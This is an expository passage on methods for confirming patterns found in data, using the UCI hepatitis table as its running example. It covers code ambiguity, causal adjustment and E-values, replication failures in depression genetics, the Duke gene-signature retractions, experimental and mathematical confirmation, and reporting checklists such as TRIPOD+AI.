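The frequencies suggest instead that code 2 means "no". Only six patients with the rarer value for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) survived. ESKNN's documentation shows the codes of ten survivors, and nine of them have code 2 for ascites, so code 2 must be the more common value. If it meant "yes", some 130 of the 155 patients would have had ascites, and those without it would have died far more often (70%, against about 13% for everyone else). Ascites is a sign of advanced liver disease, so we would expect the opposite. All ten survivors also have code 2 for a palpable spleen and for varices, which are swollen veins caused by high pressure in the blood vessels around the liver. If code 2 meant "yes" for these too, all ten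 would have had both, which is hard to believe.

The antiviral column fits the same conclusion. If 2 means "yes", 131 of the 155 patients took antivirals, even though antiviral treatment for hepatitis was still experimental in 1983. The number is 24 if 1 means "yes".

So 1 very probably means "yes", at least for the signs of liver disease, and there is no obvious reason for malaise and anorexia to be coded differently. The published rule would then mean that patients with neither malaise nor anorexia survive, which is unsurprising. The other rule would describe patients without malaise who took no antivirals. Every count for "patients with malaise" would belong to patients without it. The p-values, confidence and lift would stay the same, because they depend on how the codes divide the patients, not on what the codes mean.

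Converted copies don't resolve the question. mldata's *uci-20070111 hepatitis* (2010) has words in place of numbers and includes two 34-year-olds with identical labels in the columns shown. One of them is probably the 34-year-old in ESKNN's sample, who has code 2 for every symptom and treatment. If so, 2 was converted to "yes" for steroids and an enlarged liver, but to "no" for antivirals, fatigue, malaise, anorexia, a firm liver and a palpable spleen. Some copies may therefore mix the two readings. Without a code key from the original study, the direction of the published rules remains uncertain, though the medical evidence strongly favours reading 1 as "yes".

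### Many mechanisms for the same observations

McCormick argues that causal claims from observed data face a general version of this problem. Scientists usually observe only proxies for the process they care about, such as a symptom or a blood test, and many different processes can produce the same proxies. Let $P_X$ be the distribution of everything observed and $\mathcal{M}(P_X)$ the set of all mechanisms that would produce it. A question about the mechanism has an identified answer only if every mechanism in that set that satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same answer.

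One of his proofs, on relabelling, shows that if someone transforms a hidden quantity and changes the assumed measurement process to compensate, the observations stay the same. The hepatitis codes are a simple example, since swapping "yes" and "no" in both the patients' true values and the code key leaves the file unchanged.

Another proof limits the accuracy of any procedure that gives a single answer. Suppose two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data but imply different answers, such as "the drug helps" and "the drug harms". A procedure that uses only the data will return "helps" as often when the drug harms as when it helps. If it returns "helps" 70% of the time, it is wrong 70% of the time when the drug harms. Any such procedure has an error rate of at least 50% under one of the two mechanisms, however many rows it receives. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how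 many plausible mechanisms remain in practice. Without any new data, for example, doctors could dismiss the idea that asthma itself protects the lungs from pneumonia.

McCormick illustrates the argument with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that differed in seed shape and colour, and then crossed their offspring. The seeds of the next generation were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a theory in which each seed is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents were. More seeds from the same cross would not distinguish the theories, but crossing the hybrid plants with wrinkled green ones would, because Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds from that cross instead of 9:3:3:1.

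In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on the original cross alone and another 60 on data that included several labelled crosses, then compared their predictions for that second cross. Among networks with nearly the best accuracy, the average disagreement fell from 0.095 in the first group to 0.029 in the second, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions. This drop was almost guaranteed, since the second group's training data included the cross being predicted. It still shows that a new kind of data can settle a question that more of the same kind can't.

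He proposes three standards for research that claims to have found a mechanism.

- **A mechanism card** states what the researchers assume about the mechanism and the measurements, what those assumptions establish, and at least one result that would prove the mechanism wrong.
- **A multiplicity statement** lists the different explanations that still fit, and which conclusions hold under all of them.
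- **A discriminating test** checks the mechanism on something its rivals predict differently, such as an intervention or a new environment.

Anyone claiming that antivirals reduce deaths from hepatitis would have to explain how doctors chose whom to treat, which code means "treated", and when they measured each symptom. The hepatitis archive contains none of this information.

McCormick also considers the objection that researchers could handle the problem as ordinary uncertainty, by training many models and calibrating their probabilities. He replies that this measures uncertainty about predictions, and rival mechanisms can produce identical predictions. Another objection is that larger datasets will reveal the true mechanism. He agrees if the new data add interventions, environments or better measurements, but not if they only add rows. He accepts choosing the simplest mechanism only if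 scientists declare simplicity as an assumption and name the alternatives it excludes.

McCormick makes larger concessions to the other three objections. He accepts that the problem of giving one confident story comes partly from how software presents its answers, but thinks reporting rules have to change too. If two mechanisms give the same answer to the question at hand, he lets researchers report either, provided they leave out details on which the two differ. The strongest objection is that useful science often proceeds without identifying a mechanism. He agrees, and requires only that researchers label partial evidence as partial. This makes his position more reasonable but less radical than his title, where he tells researchers to prioritise "identifying structure" over complex models. Oh and Jin reached a similar conclusion about explanations of reliable models.

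### From an association to a causal estimate

Making a causal claim from a table requires assumptions from outside it. The steps below make those assumptions explicit, using antivirals in the hepatitis table as an example and taking 1 to mean "yes". On that reading, 22 of the 24 treated patients survived (92%), compared with 101 of the 131 untreated patients (77%).

1. **State the question as a change.** How many of these patients would have died if all of them had received antivirals, and how many if none had?

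2. **Draw the assumed causal graph.** Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The graph should include variables that nobody recorded. Here, the severity of the disease has arrows to both treatment and death, since doctors may have avoided giving experimental drugs to very sick patients. Treatment has an arrow to bilirubin, which has an arrow to death.

3. **Choose what to adjust for.** The computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door criterion gives the rule. The chosen variables must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment. In simple cases this means adjusting for common causes and leaving out anything that the treatment changes. Severity qualifies, but the table has no column for it. Malaise is a rough substitute if doctors recorded it before treatment,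 which the table doesn't show.

4. **Make the adjustment.** Among patients without malaise, all 15 treated patients survived, as did 69 of 78 untreated ones (88%). Among the rest, the figures were 7 of 9 (78%) and 32 of 53 (60%). Weighting the two groups by their size in the whole table gives survival rates of 91% with antivirals and 77% without. Malaise therefore explains almost none of the difference.

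5. **Look for an effect where there should be none.** A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounder can. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) used one to study older people who had received flu vaccine. During the flu season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people. But before the season, when the vaccine could have prevented hardly any deaths, the ratio was even lower, at 0.39. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. For antivirals, a good control would be bilirubin just before the first dose. If the treated patients already had healthier values, the drug can't be the reason. The hepatitis table has no dates, so an analyst can't run this check.

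6. **Calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be.** Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value for this in 2017. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

After the adjustment for malaise, the risk of death is 22.8% without antivirals and 8.9% with them, so the ratio is 2.56 and

$$E = 2.56 + \sqrt{2.56 \times 1.56} \approx 4.6$$

A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it multiplied the risk of death by 4.6 and was 4.6 times as common among untreated patients. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

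The argument behind the E-value goes back to the dispute over smoking. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether a hidden trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer that nonsmokers had, so to explain the difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could name a plausible trait that was so strongly linked to smoking.

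The antiviral result is much less secure. Only two treated patients died, and the 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 11. Because the interval includes 1, the E-value for the confidence limit nearest 1 is 1, and chance could explain the difference without any confounder.

An E-value also doesn't show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. Critics such as John Ioannidis have objected that it is only a transformation of the risk ratio, and that researchers can easily use a large one as false reassurance. It can also make a result look easier to explain away than it is, because it ignores how common the confounder is. Patients with ascites had about five times the death rate of the others, which is above the E-value of 4.6. Yet even if all 20 of them had gone untreated, confounding by ascites would have produced a risk ratio of only about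 1.65. An analyst who knows which confounders are likely should put their actual strength and frequency into the calculation. Randomly assigning the treatment avoids the problem, because severity then doesn't influence who receives it.

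## Replication, experiment and reporting standards

Almost every way of settling what the hepatitis table leaves open requires new patients, including assigning a treatment at random. The evidence researchers need depends on the claim. For a claim about the population, they have to find the pattern again in new rows from that population, and for a claim about other hospitals, they need rows from those hospitals. For a causal claim, they need an experiment that changes the feature. A claim about every number or every knot requires a proof, because nobody can check infinitely many cases.

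### Testing the same pattern on new cases

A replication tests a pattern that researchers fixed, ideally in a preregistered plan, before anyone saw the new outcomes. To replicate the published hepatitis rules, researchers would first have to establish whether code 1 or code 2 means "yes". If they got this wrong, they would test the opposite of the rule and might reject a real association.

Research on the genetics of depression went wrong for years because it lacked large replications. In the 1990s, psychiatric researchers began testing "candidate genes", chosen because they seemed biologically likely to matter. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, they had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, and few groups agreed with each other. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 26 of the genes and found a significant association for seven. The most famous candidate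 was SLC6A4, which is involved in transporting the brain chemical serotonin. Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in 2003 that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people who carried a short version of part of this gene. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

In 2019, a team based at the University of Colorado Boulder tested the 18 genes studied most often in connection with depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The team registered its analysis in advance, used eight measures of depression and corrected only for the 16 variants it tested, a lenient standard. Of about 120 tests for a direct link with depression, one met that standard, and the effect was tiny, with each copy of the variant associated with a 1.7% lower symptom score. None of the roughly 500 tests for an interaction with hardship, such as childhood abuse, met it. In tests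 of whole genes, DRD2 stood out in one of the two main datasets but not in the other. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked with depression than other genes were.

The same data showed a strong link between childhood trauma and depression, with trauma associated with 1.66 times the odds of depression. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of the earlier findings, that large studies measure depression too crudely. The team also ran simulations in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. Samples of this size still almost always revealed an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of finding.

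Small samples and selective publication probably explain most of the early positive findings on how candidate genes interact with experience in psychiatric disorders. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller (2011) reviewed 103 studies of these interactions, with a median sample of 345 people. Of the new results, 96% were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Researchers still publish such interactions. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers apparent interactions between single genes and exercise. According to the review, any one common variant is unlikely to have a large effect of this kind that would replicate in other samples.

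### A threshold of 5 in 100 million

Geneticists knew by 2002 that most reported links between common genetic variants and diseases failed to replicate. That year, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed more than 600 of these links. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only six of those had replicated consistently.

The field's remedy was to correct for the whole genome. Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas had worked out in 1996 what a search through every gene would require. They assumed a million tests, for which the Bonferroni correction gives

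$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 5 in 100 million. Later measurements supported the figure. The genome has many more than a million variants, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so testing all the common ones amounts to roughly a million independent tests in people of European ancestry. The threshold applies even to a laboratory that tests a single variant, because other laboratories are testing the rest. It therefore corrects for a search that many groups share, which a group that counts only its own tests can't do.

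An association with a tiny p-value can still come from a laboratory error or a difference in ancestry between patients and healthy volunteers, so geneticists came to expect replication as well. A working group convened by two US research institutes set out criteria for replication in 2007. The new sample should be independent and large enough, the population and the disease definition should be similar, and the same variant should have an effect in the same direction.

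Meeting these demands required very large studies. In one comparison of 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without, the strongest variant changed the odds by only 4.4%. Detecting that variant with 80% power takes about 34,100 people at the ordinary 5% significance level and about 170,000 at the genome-wide threshold.

Other fields could adopt the reasoning behind the genetic threshold more easily than the threshold itself. In the hepatitis table, the association between the rarer ascites value and death has a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, which would fail the genetic threshold but survives a correction for all 9,464 rules in the wider search. A threshold has to match the number of candidates, and medical tables have no natural limit on that number because an analyst can always define another cut-point or combination. Geneticists have other advantages. Their laboratories measure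 variants in much the same way, so they can pool data, and a disease can't change the genes a person inherited.

Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors made a milder proposal in "Redefine Statistical Significance" (2018), a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Studies would need samples about 70% larger to keep the same power. The lower threshold would help with a single test, but the best of 338 useless rules would still pass it quite often. Sharing data and replicating before publication would probably do more for small medical tables than any fixed threshold.

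### Why first estimates shrink

Even when an association is real, a replication usually finds a weaker one. In a study with low power, sampling error strongly affects the size of the estimate, and a significant result is less likely to reflect a true effect. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, describe a widespread but mistaken belief that a significant effect in a small sample will stay significant in a larger one.

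The reason is that researchers report estimates that pass a threshold, and an estimate passes more easily if chance has inflated it. Let $\theta$ be the true effect, $\sigma$ the standard error of its estimate and $c$ the number of standard errors needed for significance. The average estimate among those that pass is approximately

$$\theta + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(c-\theta/\sigma)}{1-\Phi(c-\theta/\sigma)}$$

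where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $1-\Phi$ the area to the right of a point. Suppose a feature divides the 155 hepatitis patients evenly and the true difference in survival is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.5. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 12.7 points, so every significant estimate is too high. Their average is 17 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 338 rules, the average rises to 27. The stricter test lets through fewer false patterns, but it exaggerates the weak true ones even more.

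Published replications fit this account. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects about half as large as the originals on average. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with samples about five times as large. Thirteen replicated, and the average effect across all 21 was again about half the original. Some of the 21 effects may not exist, in which case the real ones shrank less than that average suggests.

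#### How large a replication should be

A replication the same size as the original is usually too small. If the original p-value was 0.05 and the estimated effect was exactly right, a replication of that size has only a 50% chance of reaching significance. The table gives the sample size needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, as a multiple of the original sample size.

| Original p-value | If the estimate was right | If the true effect is half as large |
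|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

In the hepatitis table, 90% of patients in one malaise group survived, compared with 63% in the other. If the true gap is also 27 points, about 76 new patients would be enough to confirm it. If the true gap is half as wide, a replication would need about 300. It is sensible to plan for half the original effect when replicating any pattern found by searching.

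A failed replication means little if its sample was too small. The Colorado team also used a separate sample to retest 16 variants that had passed the genome-wide threshold for depression. Three replicated, but the effects were so small that the team would have expected only two to seven successes even if all 16 were real. For such cases, Uri Simonsohn's "Small Telescopes" (2015) suggests testing whether the effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably. This test requires a sample about 2.5 times the size of the original.

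### External validation and the Duke gene signatures

New patients from the same hospital share its equipment, admission policy and record-keeping habits. External validation tests a fixed model or pattern at another place or time, or in another group. For prediction models, Gary Collins and colleagues recommended in 2016 that such a test include at least 100 cases with the rarer outcome, and ideally 200. At the death rate in the hepatitis table, a test would need about 485 patients to include 100 deaths.

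A model that performs well at one new hospital may still fail at others. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and refer instead to evaluating a model's performance. A model can be highly accurate on familiar data and fail completely on other data. Gough (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life*, describes a neural network that Ankit Gupta and Christoph Adami trained to recognise small computer programs that can copy themselves. It was right 99.7% of the time on programs like those in its training data. But by altering a program step by step and checking the network's response each time, Gupta and Adami could always produce one that couldn't copy itself but that the network classified as alive with full confidence. Because they were searching for failures, this doesn't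 show how often the network would fail on ordinary new cases.

A study can report that it validated a pattern without having properly tested it. In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University announced that they could predict which cancer patients would respond to a drug. They took laboratory cell lines that were especially sensitive or resistant to the drug, picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes. The predictions appeared to succeed in independent patients, the genes made biological sense, and later papers reported similar successes with other drugs. By 2009, clinical trials were using these gene-based predictions to choose patients' treatment.

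Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, worked backwards from the published data and figures to reconstruct the Duke team's analysis. Most of the errors were simple. For the drug doxorubicin, the team listed 23 of 122 test patients as sensitive and 99 as resistant, but the source study had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The labels of the training cell lines were also reversed, so an accurate signature would have directed the drug to patients it wouldn't help. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The team's corrected list still contained duplicates, including six samples with both labels.

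The biological explanation for the signature for another drug, cisplatin, was also wrong. The published gene list was off by one row, so it named the neighbour of each gene the software had selected. Once Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list back, 41 of the 45 entries matched the software's output. The other four included the DNA repair genes that the Duke team had cited as evidence that the signature made sense. The software hadn't selected these four, and two of them came from a type of chip that the experiment hadn't used.

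A paper presented as a validation in breast cancer patients reported an AUC of 0.943 for its best single predictor. Baggerly and Coombes, trying to reproduce it, got 0.348, which is worse than guessing. Their figure is rough because they had to approximate parts of the undocumented method, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The laboratory had also processed the samples from the two treatment groups at different times, so nobody could separate the effect of treatment from that of processing date.

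Duke ended the trials in 2010, and *Nature Medicine* retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011. A US federal office concluded in 2015 that Potti had committed research misconduct. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers finalize every step of such a test, including the computer code, before trying it on independent samples. If the Duke team had done this, outsiders could have run the code on new patients without spending years working out what the team had done.

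### Confirmation by experiment

An experiment can test a pattern much more directly than a second set of records can. Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues showed this in "Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning" (2024).

1. They tested 39,312 compounds against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Of these, 512 stopped most of its growth. They also measured whether the compounds harmed human cells.
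2. They trained neural networks on the results and predicted the activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds.
3. For promising compounds, an explanation method searched for the smaller part of the molecule that was enough to produce the prediction of antibiotic activity.
4. They grouped compounds that shared such a part, obtained 283 compounds and tested them in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the groups that the explanations had picked out.
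5. One group worked against bacteria that resist common antibiotics. In mice with skin or thigh infections, a compound from this group cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold.

Researchers used the explanations to find candidates, but the evidence came from laboratory tests. Because the researchers applied the compounds themselves, no hidden confounder could explain why the bacteria died. The experiments showed what these compounds do to bacteria and infected mice, but people may respond differently. The experiments also didn't prove that the networks had learned the chemical mechanism.

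This success started from nearly 40,000 rows rather than 155, but researchers have also succeeded with far fewer. Dezhen Xue and colleagues (2016) started with measurements for only 22 alloys. They wanted a shape-memory alloy, a metal that returns to its original shape when heated, with as small a gap as possible between the temperatures at which it changes form on heating and on cooling. In each round, a model chose four new compositions from about 800,000 possibilities, and the team made them, measured them and added the results to the dataset. After nine rounds, 14 of the 36 new alloys had a smaller gap than any of the original 22.

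The model could be wrong most of the time because each mistake meant making only one more alloy. It also succeeded by finding good alloys, which didn't require a rule explaining why they were good. A researcher with 155 patients can't add 36 more on demand, so the example is most relevant where a laboratory can test a pattern quickly, for instance in cells.

### Confirmation by proof

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used explanations of a neural network to find a theorem about knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with geometric measurements, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. Before this work, nobody knew of a direct link between the signature and the geometry.

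The data included about 1.7 million knots from a catalogue and about a million random ones. A network given only the geometric measurements predicted the signature correctly for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% by chance. An explanation method then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs stood out, and a new network that used only those was equally accurate. The mathematicians combined the three into one quantity, which they called the natural slope. Predictions from a straight-line fit to the slope alone were also 78% accurate.

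They then conjectured that for every knot $K$ of a broad type called hyperbolic,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, $\text{vol}$ the volume, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The team found counterexamples by building knots of a special form. It went on to prove a corrected version,

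$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

where $\text{inj}$ is the injectivity radius, which is small if the space around the knot has a very thin part.

The false conjecture had more support than any rule from a medical table could have. It failed because it covered every hyperbolic knot, while the datasets contained only the kinds that the catalogue and the random generator produced. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that results from the network hold only for the distribution it learned from. Medical researchers face the same limit whenever they extend a rule from one hospital to all patients, but they cannot use a proof to check whether the extended rule holds.

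The network only narrowed many possible relationships to a few worth pursuing, while the mathematicians supplied the slope, the counterexamples and the proof. The approach also requires generating large amounts of data, which is possible for knots but not for patients.

### What reporting checklists require

The Duke errors survived for years largely because the published methods were too vague to check. Reporting checklists are meant to prevent this. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model, whether by regression or machine learning. Its 27 items include where the data came from, how the researchers chose the sample size and handled missing values, the full model, and whether they share data and code. It replaced a 2015 checklist written mainly for regression.

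*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents 32 questions for research that uses machine learning in any science. Nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on the questions, which cover reproducibility, data quality, leakage, uncertainty and the limits of a claim. One question is which population the claim is about, and nobody could answer it for the hepatitis table.

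Both checklists focus on models and predictions. Collins and colleagues define evaluation as measuring how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome, how accurate its probabilities are, and how useful it is in practice. A study could report all of this in full and still present an extracted rule that no one has tested. Allen and colleagues note that researchers seldom discuss or carry out the validation of discoveries drawn from interpreted models. A study that reports an extracted pattern should therefore add some information that the checklists don't clearly demand:

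- how many candidate patterns the search covered, with its thresholds and settings
- which explanation method produced the pattern, and what any other methods that the researchers tried gave
- the base rate of the outcome, beside the rule's confidence
- how often the pattern reappeared in resampled tables and in other models that predict well
- which rows suggested the pattern and which rows tested it
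- the meaning of every code.

Publishing a checklist doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) examined 152 studies of clinical prediction models built with machine learning. The median study reported 39% of the applicable items in the 2015 TRIPOD checklist, and only about 5% specified the model fully. These studies predate TRIPOD+AI, which researchers may follow more closely because it was written with machine learning in mind.

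Complete reporting also doesn't make a study sound. A team could state that it selected features on all the rows before cross-validating, and its reported accuracy would still be too high. PROBAST+AI, a companion tool from 2025, helps readers judge a prediction study's quality and risk of bias. It too deals with prediction models, so it doesn't replace the tests of individual patterns.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

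Readers usually see a pattern stated in an abstract, without the analysis behind it, so the choice of verb matters. The table gives wording that each kind of evidence justifies. The examples assume that code 1 means "yes", and those after the third row are hypothetical.

| Evidence in hand | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| An explanation that matches one trained model | "By permutation importance, this model relies on malaise" |
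| The same explanation from many good models and resampled tables | "Models that predict well on this table tend to rely on malaise" |
| A count from the rows that suggested the pattern | "Among these 155 patients, those with malaise died more often, which suggests a hypothesis" |
| A significant result after correction for the whole search, or on locked rows | "Malaise is associated with death in the population these patients came from" |
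| A large enough replication | "The association replicated, with a difference of about 14 points" |
| External validation | "The association also held at two other hospitals" |
| An adjusted estimate with stated assumptions | "If severity is the only confounder, antivirals reduce deaths" |
| A randomised experiment | "Antivirals caused a fall in deaths among patients like those in the trial" |
| A proof | "The relationship holds for every hyperbolic knot" |

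The rows aren't steps on a single scale. Replications and external validations can support "is associated with", but no number of them can justify "causes". "Drives", "determines" and "the effect of" are also causal terms, and many readers will take "risk factor" as one too.

Even a claim that a model "relies on" a feature should name the method used to measure reliance. Rawal and colleagues constructed one case in which a feature gave no information about a model's output and another in which a feature was informative. They report that their own method classified both features correctly and that two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, did not. This doesn't make SHAP's values wrong, because SHAP measures something different, but a reader who sees only "relies on" can't tell which meaning the researcher intended.

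### Rare diseases and the cost of waiting

One objection is that these standards discard good leads. If doctors will see only a hundred patients with a condition in a decade, no second sample exists, and requiring replication may mean ignoring the only evidence available.

This objection is partly right. In a table of 155 patients, a test corrected for 338 rules misses most real effects of moderate size, so a funder who treats every failed test as a refutation will discard useful ideas. But the standards restrict only what researchers claim, so anyone can still pursue the lead. Researchers can publish "These 20 patients did unusually well, and we don't know whether others would," which may prompt another clinic to look. False leads also do more harm in rare diseases, because a trial of a useless drug may enroll most of the patients another trial needs.

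Researchers can sometimes collect a second sample even when that seems impractical. Lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a lung disease, affects only a few women per million, but Francis McCormack and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the drug sirolimus with 89 patients from three countries, published in 2011. Over a year, lung function declined in patients on the placebo and stayed roughly stable in those on the drug. When a condition is chronic and a drug acts quickly and wears off, even one patient can take part in a randomised experiment by switching between drug and placebo in random order.

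A registry can also test a rule on new patients as they arrive. Suppose it fixes a rule that predicts 91% survival, against a base rate of 79.4%. The registry starts with a score of 1. For each new patient who meets the rule's conditions, it multiplies the score by 0.91/0.794, or 1.15, if the patient survives, and by 0.09/0.206, or 0.44, if the patient dies. The score is an e-value, so the registry can check it after every patient and accept the rule at the 5% level if the score ever reaches 20.

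If the 91% is accurate, the score will typically reach 20 after about 60 such patients. If the true rate is only 85% and the registry uses that figure in its calculation, it will take about 290. The registry also needs a current base rate, because better care since the 1980s would raise survival among all patients and make a useless rule look good.

Some diseases are too rare for a replication study or a clinical trial. Researchers can then look for other evidence, such as an effect in cells or animals, or a known mechanism that predicts the pattern. In the meantime, doctors may reasonably act on the pattern if the treatment is safe and there is no better option. They should tell the patient that the recommendation is a guess based on a few cases, and record the outcome to help inform decisions about later patients.
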